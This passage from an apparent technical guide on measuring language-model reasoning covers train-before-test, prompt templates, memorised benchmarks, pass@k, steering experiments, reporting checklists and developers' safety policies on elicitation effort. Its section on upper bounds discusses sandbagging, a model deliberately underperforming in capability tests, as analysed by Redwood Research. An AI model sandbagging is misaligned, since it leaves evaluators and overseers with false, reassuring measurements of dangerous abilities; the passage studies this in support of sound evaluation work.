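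The same training can therefore suit one model better than another. Shen and colleagues' voting runs didn't include Wang and Heckel's one-question stage, which might have helped Llama. An evaluator can check for this problem by sampling 32 replies to each of a few dozen questions with known answers, before and after training. If pass@32 falls sharply while pass@1 rises, the voting stage is probably suppressing some correct answers.

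### Whether training reveals a skill or teaches it

A higher score after training doesn't show that the model had the skill all along. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training that elicits a capability the model already has from training that teaches one it lacks. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, because a model with a hidden skill and a model without it can start at the same score and improve by the same amount.

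They propose measuring how much the model has to learn from the training answers. Let ℓᵢ be the model's prediction error on training answer i just before it trains on that answer, and L the final model's average error on new questions, both in bits. The excess description length is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both are at 0.2 bits by the end of 1,000 training questions. If the first model reaches 0.2 bits after only 10 questions, its EDL is about 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. If the second improves steadily through all 1,000, its average excess is 0.9 bits per question and its EDL is about 900 bits. Both end with the same score, but the second had to learn 50 times as much information. These numbers are invented, and real models will often fall between the two cases.

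Donoway and colleagues also show in simplified models that learning the answer format has a brief effect early in training. An evaluator can therefore test the model at several points during training. If nearly all of the gain comes from the first few dozen examples, that is a rough sign that the training mostly revealed what the model could already do.

By this standard, the supervised results for MMLU and GSM8K differ. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full MMLU answers instead of asking for a letter, newer models had almost no lead even without training on the task, as on ARC and HellaSwag. Their usual lead probably came from familiarity with the format. On GSM8K, the pretraining compute a model needed to rise above chance kept falling as the researchers added practice problems, dropping by more than two-thirds between 64,000 and 320,000 problems. Because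 the improvement continued for so long, this training looks more like teaching than familiarization with the format.

Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that training doesn't create the differences between models. Before any extra training, they measured how well each base model predicted recent text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv. This ranking closely matched the benchmark rankings after training, with an average τ of 0.78. But models that predict text better may also learn new tasks faster, so the differences could still come from what they learned during the extra training.

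Wang and Heckel's method can teach a model less, because it provides the correct answer only for the labelled question. The voting stage can make a model give its most common answer more consistently, but it adds no information about which answer is right. This supports their view that the Qwen base model already had most of the reasoning ability of its fine-tuned versions. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning and supervised training can each reveal existing skills or teach new ones, depending on the examples and on how far training can move the model from its starting point. This is consistent with the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models keeping their lead, since R1's solutions could teach them methods they would not have developed otherwise.

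### Training on the test questions

The voting stage uses the test questions, though not their answers, so a model could adapt to those questions instead of the task. Wang and Heckel checked for this by splitting MATH-500 into two random halves of 250 questions. They trained a range of small models on one half and tested them on both. Scores on the two halves were nearly identical, so the models had not just learned answers to the questions they had trained on.

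The check can't show that the improvement extends beyond MATH-500. Both halves have the same style, topics and answer format, so a model that learns tricks specific to them will do well on both. The check also can't detect help from reworded copies of test questions in a model's original training data. *Soft contamination* describes such copies as a source of "shallow generalization", because they can also improve answers to questions on the same task that have no copies. To claim better mathematical reasoning, an evaluator should train on one benchmark and also test on another from a different source.

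### Cost, access and equal treatment

Train-before-test requires the model's weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers don't make this easy, and argue that the providers are at fault. Evaluators still can't include a model in the comparison if they can't fine-tune it. The open models in these studies had at most 70 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much giving every model the same training would change a comparison of today's strongest models.

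Training a model on the task can take many times as much compute as testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU hours for training and 400 for testing. Wang and Heckel timed three approaches with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K.

| Method | Training time | Testing time | Total compared with testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | none | 19 minutes | 1 |
| One labelled question, then voting | 107 minutes | 19 minutes | 6.6 times |
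| Supervised training | 10 hours | 19 minutes | 32 times |

These ratios depend on the set-up. The test sampled 32 replies per question, and either kind of training would take far more time relative to a test that sampled only one. The supervised run combined two large mathematics data sets, and training on 1,000 examples would have taken much less time.

Voting is also unsuitable for some tasks. Two correct computer programs can look very different, so how often a reply to a programming problem appears is weak evidence of whether it is correct. For such tasks, the evaluator needs supervised examples or an automatic check, such as running the code.

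Using identical settings for all models can favor some over others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their standard learning rate made several models worse, including Llama 3 8B, so they used a lower one for those. They also checked that giving newer models their best learning rate didn't restore their lead on MMLU. In the voting stage on the clinical benchmark, Wang and Heckel set Gemma's learning rate to half of Qwen's. It is fairer to search for every model's settings in the same way, as Zhang and colleagues did by trying three learning rates and choosing between them on validation questions.

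Like a prompt optimiser, train-before-test replaces some of the evaluator's choices with others. The evaluator still chooses the prompt, and now also chooses the training data, learning rate, number of steps and reply limit. It makes sense to repeat the comparison with a second data set or labelled question and report both results, along with each model's untrained score under the same prompt. The untrained score is the better guide for someone who will use the model as delivered.

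## Comparing a base model with its trained version

Studies of reasoning training usually test a model before and after the training and credit the difference to the training. This comparison tends to favour the trained model, which has practised with the prompt that the researchers use in the test. The base model may never have seen that prompt. Suppose the base model scores B₀ under the test prompt and B* under the best prompt anyone has found for it, and the trained model scores T. The measured gain then has two parts:

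T − B₀ = (B* − B₀) + (T − B*).

Part of the difference in score between a base model and its trained version is an elicitation gap, which a better prompt would close without any training. Training can account only for the rest, which shrinks whenever someone finds a better prompt for the base model.

### One base model, several starting scores

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much the prompt can change a base model's score before further training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and many groups have copied the approach with Qwen2.5 models. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 base models on five mathematics benchmarks, using four prompts. DeepSeek's R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The Qwen template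 uses a chat layout and asks the model to reason step by step and box its answer. The third prompt gives four worked examples before the question, and the fourth gives only the question.

| Accuracy, in per cent | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, five benchmarks | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
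| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Question only | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

The same 7B Qwen model scores 0% or 69% on MATH-500, depending on the text around the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question resemble the start of a training text. A bare question isn't a safe default for other models, because Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer at all when the question was in the R1 template.

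The researchers then trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning, separately with each template and with the bare question. With suitable training problems, all three versions reached an average of about 40%. A paper could therefore report a gain of 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template, or 7 with the bare question. Of the 16 points gained with the Qwen template, 9 only recover what the base model lost by using that template instead of the bare question.

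Liu and colleagues describe this as templates destroying an ability that training rebuilds, but "hiding" would be more accurate than "destroying", since the untrained model still does well without the template. The results of training on different problems also suggest that the model already had the ability. Under the Qwen template, training on GSM8K's grade-school problems gave the best final score and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Such easy problems can't have taught the model much competition mathematics. Under the R1 template, training on a narrow set of problems gave worse results, so the model probably had more to learn there.

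Using the same prompt before and after training doesn't make the comparison fair. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions on MATH-500, with and without Qwen's official chat template.

| Accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent | Question only | Official chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 83.6 | 82.2 |
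| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 72.2 |

With the chat template, training appears to add 32 points to each base model, but with the bare question it adds 11 points to one and 5 to the other. The template barely affects the trained models, because they learned to answer in that layout. This fits the earlier finding that a 27-point gap between a base model and its fine-tuned versions almost disappeared once every model had the same training.

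### Memorised test questions

A base model can also get a high score because the test was in its training data. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each question. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% of all the questions correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

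Memorisation raises the base model's score, and an unfamiliar template lowers it. Wu and colleagues' results on six benchmarks make it possible to separate the two effects.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent | Questions completed word for word | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 49.5 | 35.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 11.5 |
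| Minerva (science and mathematics) | 0.4 | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 9.5 | 5.8 |

The accuracies are averages over 16 samples, so they differ slightly from the single-run scores above. With the template, the model lost 29% to 37% of its score on the three benchmarks it had partly memorised, and 22% to 49% on the three it apparently had not. The template therefore lowers scores even when the model has memorised little of the benchmark.

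The two effects also interact. When the model saw only 60% of a MATH-500 question, the chat template cut its correct answers from 53.6% to 20.2%. The bare question is the best prompt for both reasoning and recall in this model. On a memorised benchmark, B* therefore overstates reasoning, and T − B* may understate what training added. Training can also inflate T by making memorised answers easier to recall.

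Wu and colleagues think this explains a strange result from earlier work, which they reproduced. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right, raised its score on MATH-500, but the same training didn't help a Llama model. Much of Qwen's gain only brought it up to the score it already had without the template before training. To remove memory as a factor, they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best.

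This makes memorisation a good explanation, but not the only one. Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than their novelty, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers instead of marking each one right or wrong. Random rewards might also fail on such problems for those reasons.

### Gains that survive repeated runs

Small benchmarks add a third source of error. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published models with one set of software, settings tuned for each model, and several random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in sampling, so a different seed gives different replies. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three versions of it that other groups trained by reinforcement learning. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation between runs.

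| Accuracy, in per cent | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 17.3 ± 1.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 | 76.9 ± 1.8 | 30.1 ± 2.8 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 | 34.9 ± 1.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 34.4 ± 1.4 |

Liu and colleagues reported that Oat-Zero, the 7B model they trained, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 in a single run, solving 13 of 30 problems. The average over ten runs was 28.0%, or between eight and nine problems.

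LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the training methods suit the older test too closely. Memorisation could also contribute, since the base model could complete a fifth of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones. Alternatively, the 2025 problems may be too hard for models of this size to show a difference.

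Minerva gives the best evidence of a real improvement. The base model showed almost no sign of having memorised the benchmark. Its highest score in any of these studies was 21.3%, which Liu and colleagues measured by giving it the question without a template. Oat-Zero scored 34.4%, and neither the template nor memorisation seems to explain the 13-point difference.

Reinforcement learning added much less when it started from a model that had already learned to reason. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several models trained from a 1.5B model distilled from R1's solutions. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for their series, but the retest showed no significant gain. DeepScaleR did improve in the retest, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

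### Whether training adds new solutions

A real gain in average accuracy doesn't show that the trained model can solve problems the base model couldn't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly can't, and that reinforcement learning instead makes the base model's existing solutions more likely. They tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

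If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In a hypothetical example, a test has 100 problems. The base model solves each of the first 50 on 40% of tries, each of the next 30 on 2% of tries, and never solves the last 20. Training raises the success rate to 80% on the first group and lowers it to zero on the second.

| Problems solved, in per cent | Base model | Trained model |
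|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 20.6 | 40.0 |
| pass@10 | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| pass@100 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

The trained model is almost twice as good when each model gives one answer per problem, but the base model solves far more problems when each gives 100 answers and someone can check them all.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. In contrast, a distilled 7B model stayed well ahead of its base at every k, which suggests that it had learned new methods from its teacher.

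A base model given many attempts may reach some correct answers by luck. This is unlikely on programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, but AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 tries on about 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. On GSM8K, the model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems it solved least often. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for five of the six problems the researchers could judge.

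The base models outperformed their trained versions at large k even though they received the prompt used in reinforcement learning and no worked examples, and this handicap makes the result stronger. Memorisation is a reason to doubt the result, because a remembered solution that appears once in 128 tries counts as a success, and reading the solution won't reveal that the model remembered it. But the same pattern appeared with Llama models and on recent programming problems, so Qwen models' memorisation of benchmarks can't explain the whole result.

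Other studies have reached different conclusions, but most tested only much smaller values of k. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss at k = 5 or k = 10. But DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10, as Yue and colleagues would expect just before the curves cross.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with three models trained from it by reinforcement learning. They gave the base model the bare question, the prompt that worked best for it. They also trained a distilled version on R1's solutions to 920 older AIME problems.

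| AIME 2025, in per cent | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3 | 27.9 |
| SimpleRL | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| DAPO | 32.9 | 51.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 33.3 | 53.4 |
| Distilled model | 50.0 | 74.7 |

SimpleRL has almost no lead at either k, while DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero are still about 25 points ahead at k = 8. So where the curves cross, if they do, depends heavily on the training. Yue and colleagues also tested DAPO and found that its base model overtook it with enough samples.

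Wu and colleagues found a different kind of counterexample in arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 replies from the untrained model. They think the model learned to chain together single steps it could already do well. A Llama model didn't pass the same mark. More recently, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) took the opposite position from Yue and colleagues for curriculum training, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones.

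Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. In the invented example, suppose training had lowered the success rate on the 30 harder problems to 0.1% instead of zero. The trained model's pass@100 would be only 53%, but with 10,000 samples it would solve all 30. Pass@100 can't be used to tell a lost solution from a rare one. Likewise, a solution that the base model finds once in 100,000 tries will look new in any practical test. Yue and colleagues have good evidence that many gains come from solutions the base model could already find within a few hundred samples, but "no new solutions" is a stronger claim than sampling can support. For a user who takes one answer, a solution that used to appear once in 500 tries and now appears in half of them is new in practice.

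### Steering the base model with help from the trained one

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a hybrid model to test more directly whether training mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows. If it does, the base model should improve a lot when something else supplies the timing.

1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
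2. For each category, the researchers train a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.
3. To answer a question, both models predict each next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
4. If they disagree, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model as it writes the token.

The result is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

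recovery = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base).

| Recovery, in per cent | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 0.5B | 83 | 95 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5B | 71 | 83 | 88 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B | 88 | 50 | 49 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B | 94 | 60 | 49 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | −3 | 6 | −9 |
| Distilled, 8B | −3 | 1 | −6 |
| Distilled, 14B | 22 | 18 | 15 |
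| Distilled, 32B | 32 | 15 | 13 |

The average recovery is 76% for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distilled models, but the four in the table average about 8.5%. The 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Small models and easy problems raise the 76% average, which drops to 52% for the 7B and 32B models on the two harder sets.

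The fairest comparison is between the two 32B models, because they share a base model and score almost the same on MATH-500 (95.8% and 97.5%). The hybrid recovered 60% of the gap for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 15% for the distilled model. This supports the view that distillation teaches new kinds of steps, although Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may capture those steps badly.

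In the hybrid, the trained model runs beside the base model at every token and determines when to steer it and towards what. The trained model also supplied the examples for training the steering vectors and the small network that sets their strength. The timing of the steering can carry information about the problem, even though a dozen vectors can't contain the answers and the steering affects only 5% to 12% of tokens for models trained by reinforcement learning. For example, steering the base model to check its work just after a mistake helps it locate the error. Knowing when to check is a large part of solving a hard problem, so the result doesn't show that the base model could reach these scores without help.

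In control tests, the hybrid did worse than the base model when its vectors pointed in random directions. It still recovered 20% to 28% of the gap when it used real vectors from randomly chosen categories, so a modest part of the gain comes from almost any push towards reasoning.

The base model's prompt may also account for some of the recovery. Venhoff and colleagues measured 61% for Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500, while Hu and colleagues measured 70% using only the question as the prompt. The two studies used different scoring rules and token limits, but if the prompt explains the difference, a better one would close about a quarter of the gap without steering. Earlier work also suggests that the prompt matters, since a two-token opening matched reinforcement learning on this benchmark.

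### Tasks where elicitation fell short

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov et al., 2026) added seven tasks from psychology experiments, using Qwen3 models. Its method leaves the built-in reasoning mode off and has the model call itself repeatedly. At each step, the model picks one of four prompts about what to focus on, such as wording or other people's beliefs, and one of six about what to do, such as splitting up the question or checking an answer. It continues until it gives a final answer or runs out of steps.

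With Qwen3-32B, NeuReasoner matched or beat the reasoning mode on three mathematics benchmarks and came close on programming (87.6% against 88.9%). But NeuReasoner could also run Python code in these tests, so they don't isolate the effect of the prompts. It couldn't run code in the psychology tasks, where it matched or beat the reasoning mode on most, including estimating probabilities from evidence.

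NeuReasoner fell short on two tasks. In one, the model chooses between slot machines whose payouts change over time. In the other, the balloon task, each pump earns more but may burst the balloon. On a scale where random play scores 0 and people score 1, NeuReasoner raised the 32B model from 0.38 to 0.86 on the slot machines, which still didn't match the reasoning mode. On the balloon task, it raised the same model only from 0.051 to 0.055, in a single session.

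These failures show the limits of one set of ten prompts, and another set might do better. The comparison also doesn't test a model before and after training, because Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off has already had all of its training, including the training for that mode. NeuReasoner's successes therefore don't show what the base model could do. NeuReasoner also needs 11 to 39 calls to the model for each decision. Majority votes and repeated revision with the same number of calls usually did worse, which suggests that the content of the prompts matters. The researchers drew that content from their ideas about how people reason.

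### A fair before-and-after comparison

The following procedure deals with each of these problems in turn.

1. Test the exact model that the training started from. If the researchers trained a distilled or instruction-tuned model, its own base model is the wrong starting point.
2. Try the same list of prompts on both models: the bare question, the official template, the prompt from training, a few worked examples and a short opening found by search. Choose the best prompt and temperature for each model on practice questions.
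3. Test both models under the training prompt as well. The difference between the base model's two scores is the part of the gain that needs no training.
4. Use a scoring rule that accepts any clear answer and a token limit that few replies reach. Read some of the base model's failures, since it is more likely to ramble or use an unexpected format.
5. Include questions that are newer than both models, or generate new ones. For older benchmarks, show the models the first 60% of each question. If a model often completes the rest word for word, its score on that benchmark is partly memory.
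6. Run each model at least ten times on any benchmark with only a few dozen questions, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, and compare the averages.
7. Before claiming that training did or didn't add new solutions, draw several hundred samples per question from both models and plot pass@k over the whole range. Read the reasoning behind the rare successes, and limit the claim to the largest k tested.

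## Reporting a reasoning score and judging someone else's

Readers can check a reasoning score only if they know how the evaluator got it. Most academic papers leave out much of this, and developers' safety policies can be vague about how much effort an evaluator should put into elicitation.

### What published papers leave out

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "GPT" or "Claude". A DeepSeek model screened the titles and abstracts of 112,303 papers and kept 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as a medical or legal one, and gave a numerical result. It then recorded what each abstract disclosed, and what the full text disclosed for the 4,766 papers where it was machine-readable. The researchers labelled a sample by hand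 and used 231 of those papers to measure the DeepSeek model's errors.

| What the paper stated | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on, in the abstract | 2.2% (23 of 1,044 papers on reasoning models) |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the full text | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| When the test took place, in the full text | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Whether the model had tools, in the full text | 5.6% of papers on models that can use them |
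| The prompting strategy, in the full text | 71.9% |
| Every setting that applied, in the full text | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

The figure for prompting is less reassuring because it counts any description of the strategy, even one that leaves out the exact prompt. Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, looked for the exact prompt in 159 medical papers from leading journals and found it in 49%.

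About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew a conclusion about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. This estimate corrects for the DeepSeek model's errors. It would be 50.2% or 58.6% if the correction used only one researcher's labels, depending on which researcher.

The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the lag seems real but its size is uncertain.

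Gringras and Salahshoor's audit can't show whether any particular result would change if someone repeated the test with reasoning on or with a newer model. A result from an older model may still hold, and a paper that omits the reasoning setting may still have used a sensible one. The audit also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did.

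They do illustrate how much weak elicitation might lower a score, by reducing one on a programming benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. Six of the steps are estimates from other tests, and the three measured ones also switch to an older model, so the example provides little evidence about the effect of elicitation alone.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, which has 13 items.

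| Subject | Items | Bearing on elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1. Exact version; 2. Provider and access method; 3. Test dates | Indirect: a host can cut replies short, and a developer can change a model without renaming it |
| Context | 4. Model tier and why the authors chose it; 5. Whether the claim concerns the best models, models in use or one tier; 6. What the authors compared the model with | Little |
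| Configuration | 7. Reasoning on or off; 8. Reasoning effort or budget; 9. Tools and retrieval; 10. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model work over many steps; 11. Prompting strategy | Direct |
| Evaluation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence | Direct for item 12 |

The paper suggests that journals reject submissions that omit item 1, 5 or 7 of the checklist, which together would take about two sentences to report. The checklist's separate specification makes items 1 and 3 the grounds for rejection, and the two rules have not yet been reconciled.

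Item 8 should have the same status as item 7 for a reasoning score, because "reasoning on" covers any effort setting from the lowest to the highest. None of the 13 titles mentions the scoring rule, the direct-answer baseline or the number of prompts tried and dropped. Each can change a score by more than the choice between two current models.

### A minimal report

The following entries would let another evaluator repeat a test and look for the errors described in earlier sections. The example is invented.

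| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Exact model identifier, run through the developer's own service, 3–5 November 2026 |
| Prompts and their authors | Full text in an appendix; two colleagues wrote them without seeing the test questions or any scores |
| Number of templates and spread | Five templates; mean 78.2%, standard deviation 1.1 points, lowest 76.8%, highest 79.6% |
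| Direct-answer baseline | Forced, with at most 16 tokens; 41.0% |
| Reasoning budget | "High" effort, limit of 64,000 tokens; average use 8,100; 0.4% of replies reached the limit |
| Scorer | A program that compares final expressions; it agreed with a person on 99 of 100 replies |
| Tuning data | 200 practice questions from another benchmark, used to choose the effort setting |
| Methods tried | Seven templates and two effort settings; scores for the two dropped templates in the appendix |

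The last entry, on tuning, is the easiest to leave out, and readers will find it the hardest to reconstruct. The best score from 40 prompts is partly luck, but in print it can look identical to a score from the only prompt an evaluator tried. If the evaluator also trained or steered the model, the tuning entry should describe the data used for that and how they differ from the test.

### What safety policies say about effort

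Elicitation effort matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a weak attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's 2023 policy for managing catastrophic risks gave a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", saying that specific methods can become outdated.

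The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has neither rule. It took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. In it, the company promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but doesn't specify how much. The company also commits to publishing regular reports with its evaluations and their results, so an outsider has to judge its effort from those.

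An outsider could check whether a developer spent a fixed share of compute on elicitation, but the developer could spend it on a poor search. Matching an adversary's effort is a better aim, but it is difficult to verify.

The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's policy on severe risks. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's commentary on the April 2025 version, OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation" in a frontier model as a lower bound. In September 2026, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the decision by what the model can do "with the right tools and access", which is closer to a best reachable score than to an average one. These terms may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,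 that a revision was under way.

The UK's AISI tests models but is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has given agents internet access in its cyber tests, "mirroring the tools an attacker would have".

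### Why failure gives only a lower bound

OpenAI's reading of a single elicitation attempt as a lower bound follows from what a test can show. An evaluator can only try some of the possible methods, so

best score among the methods tried ≤ best score among all methods.

If a model solves a problem without being given the answer, at least one elicitation method works for that problem, whereas a failure means only that the method used didn't work on that occasion, and another might.

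More attempts with the same method help less than one might expect. Suppose a model fails a problem in 50 independent tries. The largest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 5.8%. A model with that success rate would solve the problem at least once in 100 tries 99.75% of the time. So 50 failures can't rule out near-certain success for a user who can make 100 attempts and check the answers. They also reveal nothing about other prompts. No number of repeats without the right opening would have predicted how much two tokens could raise Olmo-3-7B's score.

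### What an upper bound needs

An evaluator who claims that a model can't do something needs an argument about the elicitation methods nobody tried. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two parts of the problem.

One part concerns people who might get more out of the model than the evaluators did. The evaluators have to show that their team has more skill, time and resources than the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors may well outdo however many lone terrorists are likely to use a model, but not everyone who might work on it after its developer publishes the weights.

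The other part concerns a model that performs worse in the test than it would in use. The argument that training the model on the task can rule this out has four steps.

1. List the ways the model could underperform. Redwood Research's examples are sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, reluctance to do harmful tasks, and imitating what a person would do when the model has a better approach.
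2. Show that a model which underperforms on the test questions would probably also do so on the training questions.
3. Show that underperforming costs the model reward during training.
4. Show that training then removes the behaviour.

Each step can fail. If an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in each set, a model might hold back on only one of the ten, and that one might be in the test set. The third step fails if people write the training examples and the model's best strategy is one no person would use. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. Training such an agent to copy people could make it perform worse. The fourth step has to be tested, since training can also make a model worse.

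*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for this kind of argument about cyberattacks, with explicit claims and evidence for each.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary test, where the likely causes of underperformance are an unfamiliar prompt, a tight token limit or a scoring rule that misses correct answers. An evaluator who has checked each of these, trained the model on similar problems and seen its score level off has a decent case that the model is near its limit, but only for the methods and resources available at the time. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as elicitation methods improve, which is possible only while the developer still controls the model.

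### Judging a four-point lead

Small leads between strong models need particular care. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning the top models' scores were too close to separate them well. On such a benchmark, changing the prompt can shift a model's score by as much as the gap between models.

In this invented example, a company claims that model A reasons better than model B by 4 points. Model A scored 82.0% and model B 78.0% on 500 competition mathematics problems, with one prompt, "high" effort and a limit of 16,000 tokens. The company has published every reply, and a sceptical reader can run both models.

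**Did both models have similar settings?** The reader compares reasoning tokens instead of effort labels. A averaged 9,000 and B averaged 8,500, which is close enough. If A had used three times as many as B, the company might only have shown that more reasoning helps.

**Did the test count correct answers as wrong?** The reader checks 30 wrong replies from each model and finds no scoring errors, but 5 of A's replies and 17 of B's stopped at the token limit. The reader reruns all 22 with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A gets 2 of its 5 right and B gets 9 of its 17, which raises their scores to 82.4% and 79.8% and leaves A 2.6 points ahead.

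Before the reruns, A alone was right on 40 questions and B alone on 20. That difference of 20 exceeded the rough threshold of 2√60, or 15.5, so A's lead looked real. After the reruns, the counts are 34 and 21, and the difference of 13 is below the new threshold of 2√55, or 14.8. A is still more likely to be ahead than behind on problems like these, but chance could plausibly explain the gap.

**Who chose the prompt?** According to the company's appendix, its staff tried 12 prompts on A and used the one that scored best for both models. The reader asks two colleagues to write two prompts each and runs both models with all four. A leads by 1.2, 2.0 and 1.2 points with three of them and trails by 0.4 with the other, an average lead of 1.0 point. All four comparisons use the same 500 problems, so their rough agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that A leads only because those problems happen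 to suit it.

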